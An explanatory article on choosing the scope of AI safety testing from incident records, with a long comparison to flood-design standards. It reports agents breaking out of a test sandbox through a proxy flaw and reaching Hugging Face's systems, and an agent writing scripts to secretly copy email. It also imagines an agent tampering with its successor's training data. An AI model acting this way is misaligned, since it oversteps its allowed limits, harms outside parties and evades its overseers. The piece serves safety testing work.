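# Choosing the scope of safety testing for rare, severe AI failures from historical incident records

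## What does it mean to set the scope of safety testing from past incidents?

Safety testing of an AI system means running it on chosen inputs, or letting it act in chosen surroundings, to find out whether it fails in ways that could harm people. No programme of tests can cover every failure, so someone has to choose its scope, which is the set of failures and conditions it will cover. Common failures need little thought, since almost any sample of ordinary use will contain them. The difficult choices concern failures that are both rare and severe, which a test can easily miss.

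A team testing a new AI agent might have enough money for a dozen serious test campaigns and a list of sixty incidents involving earlier agents. The team could rebuild the worst incidents and check whether the new agent repeats them. It could combine conditions from several incidents into something worse than any of them. It could also test for failures that aren't on the list, using theory or expert judgement to decide which tests to build. Money spent on one option can't be spent on the others, so the team has to decide before it starts how far beyond the list to go.

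Testing scope is commonly set by starting from a list of past incidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys unsolved questions at each stage of managing risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. It notes that AI risk standards recommend incident reports on similar systems as one source for identifying what might happen, but that past incidents cannot reflect those that have yet to occur. It lists as an open problem how developers could systematically identify events without historical precedent.

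Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An incident record is any collection of reported incidents and near misses, whether public or held by a company. *Defining an “AI Incident”*, from a public collection of AI failures called the AI Incident Database, explains that aviation uses the words differently. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident is an event that substantially raised the risk of an accident, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. The database's editors have no fixed definition of an AI incident and accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules.

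### Recorded, reasonably expected and unprecedented failures

An AI agent with internet access that acts outside its permitted task can illustrate all three classes. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run code, open web pages or send messages as well as write text. According to an opinion article, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 that call this kind of event a "control incident". They define it as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary.

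A **recorded failure** is one that has already happened and been entered in an incident record. The best-known case is Incident 1604 in the AI Incident Database. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking abilities. The models found a vulnerability in a package-registry proxy, a server that lets an isolated machine download software without open internet access, and got outside their sandbox's network boundary. They then allegedly reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, and accessed solutions to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI attributed it to its own models on 21 July. A team is testing for a recorded failure if it gives a new agent a similar test with a comparable flaw planted in the proxy.

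A **reasonably expected failure** is a new combination of conditions that already appear in the incident record. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a near miss that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. After a reset of its context, the text a model works from, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. In Incident 1604, agents did carry out unauthorised actions on live systems. Combining the two gives a failure in which an office agent with access to a real mailbox loses its context, writes such a script and runs it. Even if no entry describes that event, the team can justify a test for it because each part comes from the record.

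An **unprecedented failure** depends on a condition or mechanism absent from the incident record. For example, an agent might alter its successor's training data so that the next model also tends to leave its sandbox. If no recorded incident involves an agent passing a behaviour on to a later model in this way, a team can't derive this failure by combining past incidents and needs some other reason to test for it.

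People can disagree about which failures are reasonably expected and which are unprecedented. Hindustan Times quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, as saying that loss-of-control events had so far occurred in cyberspace "but they could easily occur in financial markets". He may mean that an agent with a brokerage account could place unauthorised trades to reach its target. That failure would differ from Incident 1604 only in where it happens, so it is reasonably expected provided that firms do give agents such accounts under similarly weak limits. Flood engineers do something similar, called transposition, when they take a recorded storm and place it over another basin where the same conditions could produce it. But Russell may instead mean a crash in which many firms' agents react to one another's trades. Incident 1604 does not contain that mechanism, so the team would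 have to find it elsewhere in the record or treat the failure as unprecedented.

Whether a new failure counts as unprecedented also depends on how specifically the tester describes past incidents. If the tester describes Incident 1604 as "software did something its owners did not want", hardly any failure will count as unprecedented, but if the description includes the proxy's version number, every new failure will. Asking which conditions and mechanisms a failure needs avoids both extremes, though it leaves plenty of room for judgement.

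Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* quotes OpenAI calling the July breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", while Hugging Face wrote that it matched an "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. Under the definitions above, a failure is reasonably expected only if its conditions have already occurred, so a forecast is not enough. Whether they had occurred depends on whose record one consults. OpenAI later said that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from the same technical document that the company had also missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and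 breaking out of their test environments. An intrusion into an outside company was arguably a reasonably expected failure before July for a tester inside OpenAI who had seen those signs, but a tester elsewhere had much less evidence.

Public records also lag behind the incidents they describe. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold Security counted 59 publicly reported cases of agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend, with a median of 70 days from the first action to disclosure. In October OpenAI disclosed more cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. A team that sorts failures into the three classes should therefore write down which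 record it used and the date it used it.

### Tail risk and exposure

Risk combines the probability of an outcome with its severity. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, a former ExxonMobil engineer describes the usual way to assess risk. Assessors round probabilities to the nearest power of ten, sort consequences into grades, and state everything per year so that the numbers are comparable. The article's invented examples include a 1 in 10 chance that a valve scalds a worker and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a toxic gas leak poisons an operator.

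Tail risk is the risk from the rarest and most severe outcomes, and it can exceed all other risk even when no such outcome has been recorded. In a made-up example, one failure costs $1,000 and has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $100 a year. Another costs $50 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance, for an expected loss of $5,000 a year. Ten years of records will probably include the $1,000 failure, but they have only about a 0.1% chance of including the $50 million one, which accounts for about 98% of the expected loss. A team that set its test budget in proportion to past losses would most likely spend nothing on testing for the $50 million failure.

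Incident counts are also uninformative without a measure of exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, such as the number of queries, hours of agent work, or miles traveled. The AI Incident Database editors cite an 81-fold fall in aviation fatalities since 1970 per passenger mile. A raw count of deaths would also reflect the growth of air travel. Manifold's 59 cases are a raw count. If companies run agents for twice as many hours next year and the count doubles, agents will be no more dangerous per hour of work, though the public will face twice as many incidents.

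The kind of exposure matters as well as the amount. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, or about 8%. Investigators found no resulting harm, so these were near misses. This is not the failure rate of commercial products, as the Eurasia Review article stresses, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of what the agents could do. The runs show that such actions occur under those conditions, but a rate for ordinary office use would need a count of ordinary office runs.

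### The same arithmetic for a river and a chatbot

Hydrologists describe how rare a flood is by its annual exceedance probability, the chance that a flood at least that large occurs in any one year. The inverse of this probability is the return period, or recurrence interval. *Floods*, an explainer from the US Geological Survey, equates a 10% annual chance with a return period of 10 years, 1% with 100 years and 0.2% with 500 years. A "100-year flood" therefore has a 1% chance of occurring every year, including the year after one occurs.

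Over several years the chances add up, though not by simple addition. If the chance of the flood in one year is 1%, the chance of escaping it is 0.99. The chance of escaping it for 30 years running is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, which is about 0.74. The chance of at least one such flood is therefore

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

The absence of a rare event from a historical record is weak evidence that the event cannot happen. FloodSmart's *What's Your Flood Risk?*, a page for American homeowners, puts the chance of flooding over a 30-year mortgage in a high-risk zone at 1 in 4. By the same odds, a gauge with 30 years of measurements has about a 74% chance of having recorded no 100-year flood, and a gauge with 100 years of measurements still has about a 37% chance.

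The same arithmetic applies to testing AI systems, but with much larger numbers. Before release, testers run a system on a limited sample of inputs, called the evaluation set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that these sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give an example with a far larger test, in which one in every hundred million prompts would probably get a chat model to do something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would contain 0.01 of these prompts on average, so it would have about a 1% chance of including any. A deployment of ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred.

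| Case | Chance per trial | Number of trials | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood during a 30-year mortgage | 1 in 100 | 30 years | 0.3 | 26% |
| Dangerous prompt in the test | 1 in 100 million | 1 million prompts | 0.01 | about 1% |
| Dangerous prompt in deployment | 1 in 100 million | 10 billion prompts | 100 | practically 100% |

All three rows use the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance per trial and n is the number of trials. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, the test would need about 300 million prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Dividing the return period by the number of prompts per day converts it into time. At a billion prompts a day, a dangerous prompt arrives about every two and a half hours.

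The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one trial does not affect the next, but neither assumption holds exactly. Floods become more or less likely when people dam a river or build over its basin, and USGS scientists re-estimate the 100-year level after such changes or when new data arrive. Chatbot users copy prompts that worked for somebody else, so dangerous prompts can come in clusters. Jones and colleagues relax the first assumption by giving each query its own probability of producing the bad behaviour. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of each query's probability of not producing that behaviour, which reduces to the flood formula when every query carries the same risk.

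An AI system can pass its safety tests and still fail in deployment because it handles far more inputs there, or because those inputs differ in kind. Testers learn little from a million office tasks about what an agent does when it finds a flaw in a proxy if none of the tasks contains such a flaw. Drawing more prompts from the same source makes the test larger but doesn't add the missing kind of input, so the choice of which conditions to include matters a great deal.

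### Why floods are the comparison

Engineers in many fields consider only scenarios they find credible. The engineer writing for MIRI counts an exploding reactor as a credible scenario in the oil and gas industry, but not a meteor strike on the plant. The rule is sensible, but the assessor has to decide what counts as credible. In the same article, the engineer treats human extinction as the worst credible outcome of advanced AI, while conceding that there is hardly any historical data on the question. A reader could accept the rule for reactors and meteors but reject this conclusion about AI, and the rule provides no way to settle the disagreement.

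Flood engineers had to be more explicit about how far beyond the record a design must go, because they were designing dams and levees against floods larger than any in their short records. USGS asks for ten or more years of data before estimating a return period. Setting the standard too low or too high could be expensive. For flood insurance, the US government settled on the 1% flood, which officials thought was a "fair balance" between protecting the public and overly stringent regulation, according to USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. For some large structures, engineers used a rule without a stated probability, the standard project flood, which takes the most severe combination of conditions reasonably characteristic of a region and leaves out extremely rare combinations. The test team with its list of sixty events needs something close to this second rule, which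 would let it go beyond what has happened but still set a limit.

The comparison is an analogy, and a single search turned up no AI standard that adopts a design flood. Ziosi and colleagues take their examples of numerical risk limits in older industries from aviation and nuclear power. The analogy is weak in some respects. A river basin usually changes over decades, but a developer can replace a model within months and give the new one tools the old one lacked. The agents in Incident 1604 also found the flaw in the proxy themselves, whereas a flood does not search for the low point in a levee.

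## How do engineers decide which flood a structure must withstand?

Engineers size a dam or levee for a particular flood, called the design flood, and accept that a larger one may overwhelm it. In the United States they have mostly chosen that flood using three standards: the 1% flood, the standard project flood and the probable maximum flood. The probable maximum flood comes from the most severe combination of conditions reasonably possible in the river's basin.

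| Standard | How engineers derive it | Stated annual probability | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% flood | Statistical analysis of measured river flows | 1 in 100 | Flood insurance and many levees |
| Standard project flood | A severe storm from the region, moved over the basin, leaving out the most extreme storms | None | Levees and floodwalls that protect towns |
| Probable maximum flood | The largest storms on record, moved over the basin and enlarged | None | Spillways of dams whose failure would kill people |

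The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which has built thousands of miles of American levees, did not rely on river measurements alone. *Standard Project Flood Determination* (1965), a manual the Corps first issued in 1952, explains why. The size of a flood depends on how much rain falls, how fast, in what order and where, and on how much water the soil and reservoirs can hold. In most storms at least one of these conditions keeps the flood down, so river gauges mostly record floods far smaller than the basin could produce. The Corps concluded that statistics on past flows are seldom, if ever, a reliable guide to a basin's extraordinary floods.

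In late May 1903, rain over the Kansas River basin produced an estimated peak flow of 260,000 cubic feet per second at Kansas City. In July 1951, nearly the same total rainfall produced a peak of 510,000. Where each burst of rain falls and whether it coincides with water already coming down the river can matter as much as the total. The case for testing an AI system for reasonably expected failures rests on similar reasoning.

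### From a region's storms to a standard project flood

Engineers first decide which storms are relevant. The Corps defined a region as the area around a basin where weather and terrain are similar enough to compare storms with reasonable reliability. A region could be very large in the eastern half of the country, where the land is fairly even, but had to be small in parts of the West with extreme terrain.

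The manual's example is the 11,700-square-mile basin of the Cumberland River above the Old Hickory dam site in Tennessee. Engineers listed about 30 storms that had occurred within a few hundred miles and averaged more than 6 inches of rain over 5,000 square miles. They then dropped the less important summer and autumn storms, because the ground sheds more water in winter. They also dropped some winter storms whose rainfall pattern did not line up with the basin, which left 19.

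At this stage engineers may also exclude extraordinarily severe storms as too unusual and extreme to serve as the standard. Under the manual, they decide by comparing the region's major storms, with help from meteorologists. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Flood Damage Reduction* (1999), a chapter of its policy digest, gives firmer guidance, under which engineers develop the standard project storm by studying the region's major storms "excluding the most extreme".

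Next, engineers transpose the remaining storms to the basin they are studying. Meteorologists at the Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, advised on whether each of the 19 storms could have occurred over the Cumberland and how much its rainfall would need to change. They considered one position over the lower basin and one over the upper. For the seven most important storms, engineers laid the outline of the basin over a map of the rainfall and measured how much would have fallen inside it. They could rotate the rain pattern by up to about 20 degrees to fit the basin better.

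The engineers compared the seven adjusted storms, considering the season and what the reservoirs would do, and chose the storm of 23–27 March 1913. They were moving a real storm to a new place, so they did not have to invent one or combine the worst features of several.

To convert rain into river flow, the engineers divided the basin into seven parts and calculated the rain on each in six-hour steps. They subtracted 0.02 inches an hour for water soaking into the ground, a rate taken from actual winter floods in the area. Corps engineers usually convert the remaining water into a flow at the dam with a unit hydrograph, which describes how a river rises and falls after a given depth of runoff. To estimate how full the reservoirs would be when the storm arrived, the engineers assumed that it followed three months of flows recorded in the winter of 1932–33, when runoff was about 25% above average.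 The Corps admitted that this choice was arbitrary and that another engineer might choose differently.

For most basins under about 1,000 square miles in the eastern and central states, the Corps did much of this work in advance by analysing the region's major storms and publishing maps of the standard project storm's rainfall. An engineer could look up a rainfall depth, adjust it for the size of the basin and the length of the storm, and then calculate the runoff. The Corps conceded that the maps required some arbitrary assumptions, but accepted them so that its offices would produce consistent estimates.

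The resulting storm is severe but not a worst case. On average, about 10% of the storms the Corps had studied equalled or exceeded the standard's rainfall. The Corps took this as a sign that the standard storm was "not of unprecedented magnitude regionally", although it was a major one. The 10% is a share of storms that were already large enough to study, not the chance of such a storm hitting a given basin in a year. If an AI test team with a list of sixty incidents copied the proportion, it would choose a scenario that about six of them had matched or exceeded. The more minor incidents the list included, the less demanding that scenario would be.

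The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers did not assign the standard project flood a frequency. The probability would vary with basin size and other factors, and the agency did not think it feasible to give a specific figure in general. According to the manual, the flood is usually up to 60% of the probable maximum flood for the same basin, with 50% as a representative figure. Engineers could use 50% as a shortcut for reservoirs. By 1999 the Corps had made 50% the rule for all projects west of the 105th meridian, which runs close to Denver, so the standard project flood there no longer depends directly on which storms are characteristic of the region.

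The Corps used the standard project flood as a benchmark to compare the protection that different towns received, because a town's own river record could be misleading if it was short or covered an unusual run of years. The design flood could be larger or smaller than this benchmark. Protecting everybody against the probable maximum flood would usually have cost too much, and the works would sometimes have destroyed much of the property along the river. But the Corps thought designers should generally aim for the standard project flood where human life and unusually valuable property were at stake. It warned them not to choose a design flood based only on average annual benefits, which leave out the value of security against a disaster.

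### The probable maximum flood

For the probable maximum flood, engineers use the same recorded storms but keep the most extreme ones. They begin with the probable maximum precipitation, traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, area, location and season. They then adjust their assumptions about soil, snowmelt and river channels to get the largest flood reasonably possible. The Corps has used this flood for high-hazard structures "where failure cannot be tolerated".

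The method grew out of the same storm that the engineers later moved over the Cumberland. That storm caused the flood of March 1913, which killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a review by twelve experts, the Miami Conservancy District then had to estimate the largest rainfall possible over Ohio's Miami River. The district compiled a catalogue of extreme storms from around the country and devised transposition to place them over its basin.

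In the 1940s, Weather Bureau scientists added moisture maximization, which increases a recorded storm's rainfall to allow for wetter air. Suppose a storm dropped 10 inches of rain when the column of air held 2 inches of water, and the air at that location can hold at most 2.6 inches. Engineers would multiply the rainfall by 2.6/2, or 1.3, and get 13 inches. The calculation assumes that rainfall rises in proportion to the moisture in the air.

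Thunderstorms can miss every official gauge, so after a great storm investigators measured the rainwater in whatever containers had been standing outside. The catalogue's most valuable entries often came from these measurements. More than 400 such measurements describe the storm of July 1942 near Smethport, Pennsylvania, where the affected area had no standard gauges. One, from a mason jar, set a world record of 780 millimetres in four and a half hours. Investigators put more effort into these surveys in some decades than in others, as the federal dam-building programme's priorities changed. The National Academies therefore warn that the catalogue is incomplete and that nobody can say in detail what is missing.

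Estimates of the probable maximum are usually more sensitive to transposition than to any other step. For much of the eastern United States, they depend heavily on how far from its original location engineers assume the Smethport storm could have occurred. Several recent state studies produced estimates 20% to 60% below the latest federal ones, largely because they restricted where a few crucial storms could occur. Both sets of estimates used the Smethport storm, so much of the gap comes from judgement about where a storm like it could happen. An AI test team makes a similar judgement when it decides which other systems could have an incident that has happened to one system.

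### How dam standards rise with the consequences of failure

Dam regulators apply the probable maximum flood only to some dams. They classify dams by size and by the consequences of failure. A high-hazard dam is one whose failure or misoperation would probably kill people. Failure of a significant-hazard dam would kill nobody but could cause economic loss, damage the environment or cut off essential services. Failure of a low-hazard dam would have lesser consequences. These hazard classes do not describe a dam's condition, so a new, well-built dam above a town is still high-hazard.

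The required flood rises with the dam's hazard class. For high-hazard dams, many states require the full probable maximum precipitation, according to the National Academies, while others accept a fraction of it. Washington, Colorado and California use rainfall with a stated, very low annual probability. For significant-hazard dams, states use either a fraction of the maximum or a stated probability. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has discouraged the use of fractions. Neither the probable maximum nor half of it has a known probability, so a regulator that halves the requirement can't tell how much more risk it is accepting. Some states also hold new dams to stricter criteria than existing ones.

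A dam can move into a higher hazard class, even if the dam and the river stay the same, when people build houses downstream and a failure that would once have flooded fields could now kill residents. Engineers call this "hazard creep". Of the 91,750 dams in the national inventory, 16,564 are high-hazard. That is about 52% more high-hazard dams than in a count FEMA published in 2012, although some of the increase may come from better data and reclassification. The hazard from an AI model can grow in the same way when customers connect it to more important systems, so a scope of testing that suited its first uses may be too narrow for later ones.

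### The New Orleans levees

The hurricane defences of New Orleans relied on a coastal version of the standard project flood. In 1962 the Corps planned levees, floodwalls and barriers against the "standard project hurricane", the most severe storm reasonably characteristic of the area, and Congress authorised the project in 1965. The Government Accountability Office later described that storm as roughly a fast-moving Category 3 hurricane, and its *Army Corps of Engineers* testimony implies that Category 4 and 5 storms exceeded the standard.

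The planners also had a "probable maximum hurricane", the most severe storm they thought possible in the area. The fullest account of their decisions is *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008), which the Corps commissioned from two independent water policy experts. They found that cost had played no part in the choice of the standard hurricane. They also found that, according to the 1962 calculations, the planned heights would have held back the still-water surge from both the standard hurricane and the probable maximum one. Based on those calculations, the standard's omissions did not seem to leave the city exposed.

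Two hurricanes soon undermined those calculations. Betsy, in 1965, had wind speeds and a central pressure close to those of the standard hurricane, but the Corps added 1 to 2 feet to its planned heights because of the storm's wind field and waves. Camille passed near the city in 1969 with stronger winds and a lower central pressure than the probable maximum hurricane of 1962, which was supposed to be the worst case.

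In 1979 the National Weather Service made both of its reference hurricanes more severe. The Corps did not adopt the revision for New Orleans, and the design heights took no account of new storm data after 1968. Woolley and Shabman explain that the local Corps office believed the 1965 law tied it to the original storm. The office also wanted every part of the defences to offer the same protection, which would be hard to achieve if only the unfinished parts met a newer standard. They add that money was short, as the estimated cost had risen from $80 million to more than $700 million by 2005. In 1985 the plan switched from barriers at the entrances to Lake Pontchartrain to higher levees along its shore, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting New Orleans*, the original and final designs were both meant for roughly a Category 3 surge.

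The effect of the 1979 revision on the required height was uncertain. A 1993 pilot study found that, under one set of assumptions, the revision raised the calculated surge by 1 to 2 feet for certain storm tracks. Under another set, it made little difference. In 1994 the local office asked to study the actual level of protection, but decided that the computer model needed more work. An independent review approved the improved model in 2004.

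Many of the defences were also lower than designed. Builders measured heights from a national reference level that the Corps assumed matched local sea level but was actually lower. The land was sinking too. When surveyors corrected the area's benchmarks in the early 1980s, the Corps kept using the old ones, partly because raising finished structures would have been too expensive.

Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. It left more than 1,600 people dead or missing and presumed dead along the Gulf Coast, and caused nearly $28 billion in direct flood damage in greater New Orleans. The Corps set up an engineering inquiry, the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force. According to Woolley and Shabman, it found that most of the breaches happened where water came over the top, but that four happened before the water reached the top of the walls: one on the 17th Street Canal, two on the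 London Avenue Canal and one on the Inner Harbor Navigation Canal.

These breaches call for different remedies. Designing for a more severe hurricane, or measuring heights correctly, might have reduced the overtopping, but it would not necessarily have saved the walls that gave way with water still below their tops. The Corps had designed the outfall-canal walls under 1989 guidance that allowed shallower steel piles, a saving it thought a field experiment had supported. Similarly, testing an AI system in a severe scenario can't replace testing it in milder ones, because a safeguard may fail well within the conditions its designers meant it to handle.

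After Katrina, Congress chose a flood protection target with a stated probability. A law of June 2006 authorised the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers to raise the defences to the level needed for certification under the national flood insurance programme (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, 2014). That programme uses the 1% flood, which has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year.

### From fixed margins to risk-based analysis

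The Corps began to change how it handled uncertainty well before Katrina. For decades it had set the height of many levees by calculating the water level in the 1% flood and adding 3 feet. This extra height, called freeboard, was meant to allow for waves, floating trees and ice, settling of the levee, and errors in the calculated water level.

Corps engineers and local partners criticised the rule in the 1990s because two towns could both have the required 3 feet and still face very different chances of flooding. The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000) explains the problem by comparing two kinds of river. Suppose that a flow 20% above the design flow raises the water by 5 feet in a narrow channel but by only 1 foot on a broad plain, where it can spread out. A levee with 3 feet of freeboard would fail in the narrow channel but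 have 2 feet to spare on the plain.

The Corps proposed an alternative, risk-based analysis, at a workshop in 1991 and made it official policy in 1996. Engineers describe their uncertainty about three relationships: how often a given flow occurs, how high the river rises at that flow, and how much damage the water does at that height. They combine the three to estimate the range of possible damage and the probability that a levee of a given height will contain a given flood. For example, an engineer might report that a levee has a 90% chance of containing the 0.5% flood if it occurs. Engineers don't have to calculate this probability when they use a fixed 3 feet of freeboard.

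The change left open how safe a levee should be. Federal planning rules already required the Corps to recommend the project with the greatest net economic benefit, and its 1999 policy digest specified no minimum level of performance. The National Research Council gives the example of a town that wants protection from the 200-year flood when the most economical levee would stop only the 85-year flood. The town would have to pay the whole cost of the extra height. In 1952 the Corps had warned its engineers against choosing a design flood on average benefits alone, so this was a change of priorities as well as method. The new approach let towns see how much risk remained, but a poor town might not be able to afford to reduce it.

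Over the past two decades, federal dam agencies have also moved to weighing the likelihood of a flood, the chance that the dam fails in it, and the consequences. A revised standard for nuclear facilities has replaced the probable maximum flood with a probabilistic analysis. The National Academies found that dam agencies still use the probable maximum as an informal check on their probability estimates. They can't use it directly in the calculation because the traditional method gives a depth of rain without a probability.

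### Redefining the probable maximum

The 2024 review also questioned the traditional assumption that rainfall has a physical upper bound. The committee found no compelling case for one in either physics or statistics. Even if a bound exists, the existing estimates of it are unreliable, because engineers based them on limited observations and subjective choices. Real storms have exceeded some of them. In September 1983, a storm near Prescott, Arizona, produced 1.14 times the estimated maximum for six hours of rain over 100 square kilometres.

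The committee also criticized the steps that lead to the estimate. Neither models nor observations have supported the assumption behind moisture maximization, and the committee called the method a plausible engineering safety factor without a solid scientific foundation. The standard procedures did not account for climate change. National updates stopped in 1999, and some regions had gone more than 60 years without one. The current federal figures for the Carolinas date from 1978, so they predate the October 2015 rains that contributed to 50 dam failures in South Carolina.

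The old standard has still worked well in practice. The National Academies acknowledge that high-hazard structures very rarely fail from floods beyond their design criteria. That record is compatible with their criticism, because a very cautious estimate can protect a dam for decades without being a true maximum. But the owner can't use the record to calculate how much danger remains or how quickly a warming climate is adding to it.

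The committee proposed redefining the probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain over a particular area and duration "with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded, for a specified climate period". The name would keep the word "maximum", but the definition would allow for a larger storm. Each estimate would also apply to a stated period, such as the present climate or a future one, so engineers would expect to revise it.

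The definition doesn't specify the probability, so someone must choose it. Rough assessments put the annual chance of rain exceeding today's estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The National Academies calculate that if each of the 16,000 high-hazard dams had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of facing rain beyond its limit, about two would fail catastrophically every year, which the public would probably not accept. At 1 in 10 million, there would be about one failure in 600 years. A small risk at each dam adds up across thousands of dams, much as a very rare chatbot failure becomes routine over billions of prompts. The committee left the choice to federal and state agencies working with dam safety officials, because it depends on how much risk society will accept.

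Estimating such rare rainfall is hard because most records cover only 10 to 100 years, and short records need their own statistical methods. For the long term, the committee recommended running detailed climate models many times from slightly different starting conditions. Scientists could then find the rainfall depth that the simulated storms exceed at the chosen rate. This would reduce reliance on individual judgement about where a storm might travel, but it would make the answer depend on the model. The committee acknowledged that simulated extreme storms are sensitive to how a model represents clouds and turbulence, and it recommended a separate project to decide when the models are good enough. In a dam safety conference paper, *Probable Maximums Should Probably Have Rare Probabilities*, Kinder and Margo (2025) also identified credible extrapolation to such rare events as a technical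 challenge. They expected even the change of definition to have significant implications for dam safety programmes.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and climate agency, is responsible for the new estimates. *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires NOAA to plan to update them within six years of the committee's report and at least every ten years after that. In each update, NOAA must consider changes over time in the underlying risk (non-stationarity).

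Work on the data has progressed furthest. NOAA launched a public library of historic extreme storms in 2026 (*Learning from the past*). In October, project lead Kelly Mahoney reported that it had grown to 40 storms, dating from 1996 to 2024 (Mahoney 2026, *Project Updates*). The Corps was loading about 1,190 events from older federal studies and 555 gridded events into its own database. NOAA expected the first of its long, detailed climate simulations to finish in early to mid 2027.

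Work on the new definition has gone more slowly. In September 2026 NOAA's project page still described the probable maximum as the greatest depth of rain "meteorologically possible". NOAA had drafted plans for a working group with a subcommittee on the definition, but was still revising them in October. The project is scheduled to run until 2030, but the infrastructure law that funded its start provided money only through September 2026. In late 2025 Mahoney wrote that it was unclear what funding would follow.

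## What do records of AI incidents contain, and what do they miss?

Anyone choosing tests for an AI system has to work largely from news stories, whereas flood engineers had a catalogue, though incomplete, of storms that investigators had measured on the ground. The four main public collections of AI incidents differ in who enters a case and what qualifies.

Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database. The working definition of an incident in its editors' guide is "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents around May 2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and 123 named people had supplied 84% of them. Most contributors pass on articles about incidents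 they happen to read about, though some also set up keyword alerts.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to give policymakers evidence. The monitor uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news service. An "incident" must have led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. A "hazard" could plausibly lead to an incident. Around May 2026, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

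A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also accepts reports from the public. Its definition of an incident covers potential as well as actual harm but requires that the event "becomes public" (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type of harm and severity. It has no cases of its own, so a pattern that appears in both the tracker and the database is not independent confirmation.

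| Record | Who or what selects cases | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors, from volunteers' submissions | Alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system |
| OECD monitor | Language models, from clusters of news articles | Actual harm (incidents) or plausible future harm (hazards) |
| AIAAIC Repository | Its compilers, with submissions from the public | A public event that causes or could cause harm |
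| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Language models classify entries from the AI Incident Database | Whatever that database has accepted |

The OECD monitor's total is larger partly because it can count the same incident more than once. Its software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so coverage that appears weeks later can become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

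Counts in the AI Incident Database partly reflect what its editors chose to research. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 entries that the editors added between May and July 2026. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election prompted him to search the local press, working backwards in time, and at least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo. He therefore warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. Many entries are also old. For example, the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page for September 2026 includes a police lieutenant's misuse of a licence-plate reader, which a local news station had reported in October 2022.

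Most entries have little to do with the failures that worry testers of advanced agents. In Atherton's grouping, 27 of the 148 entries involve scams and impersonation, 25 involve political influence, and 11 involve agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse. Across the whole database, MIT classes about half of incidents as intentionally caused and only 2% as happening before deployment. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. A team that drew its tests at random from these entries would spend much of its effort testing for fraud.

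### From harm to entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a harm must pass to appear in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and definition. Suppose an AI agent at a water utility skips a filter replacement and logs it as done, and several hundred people fall ill over the next month. The incident would have to pass all six stages to appear in the database.

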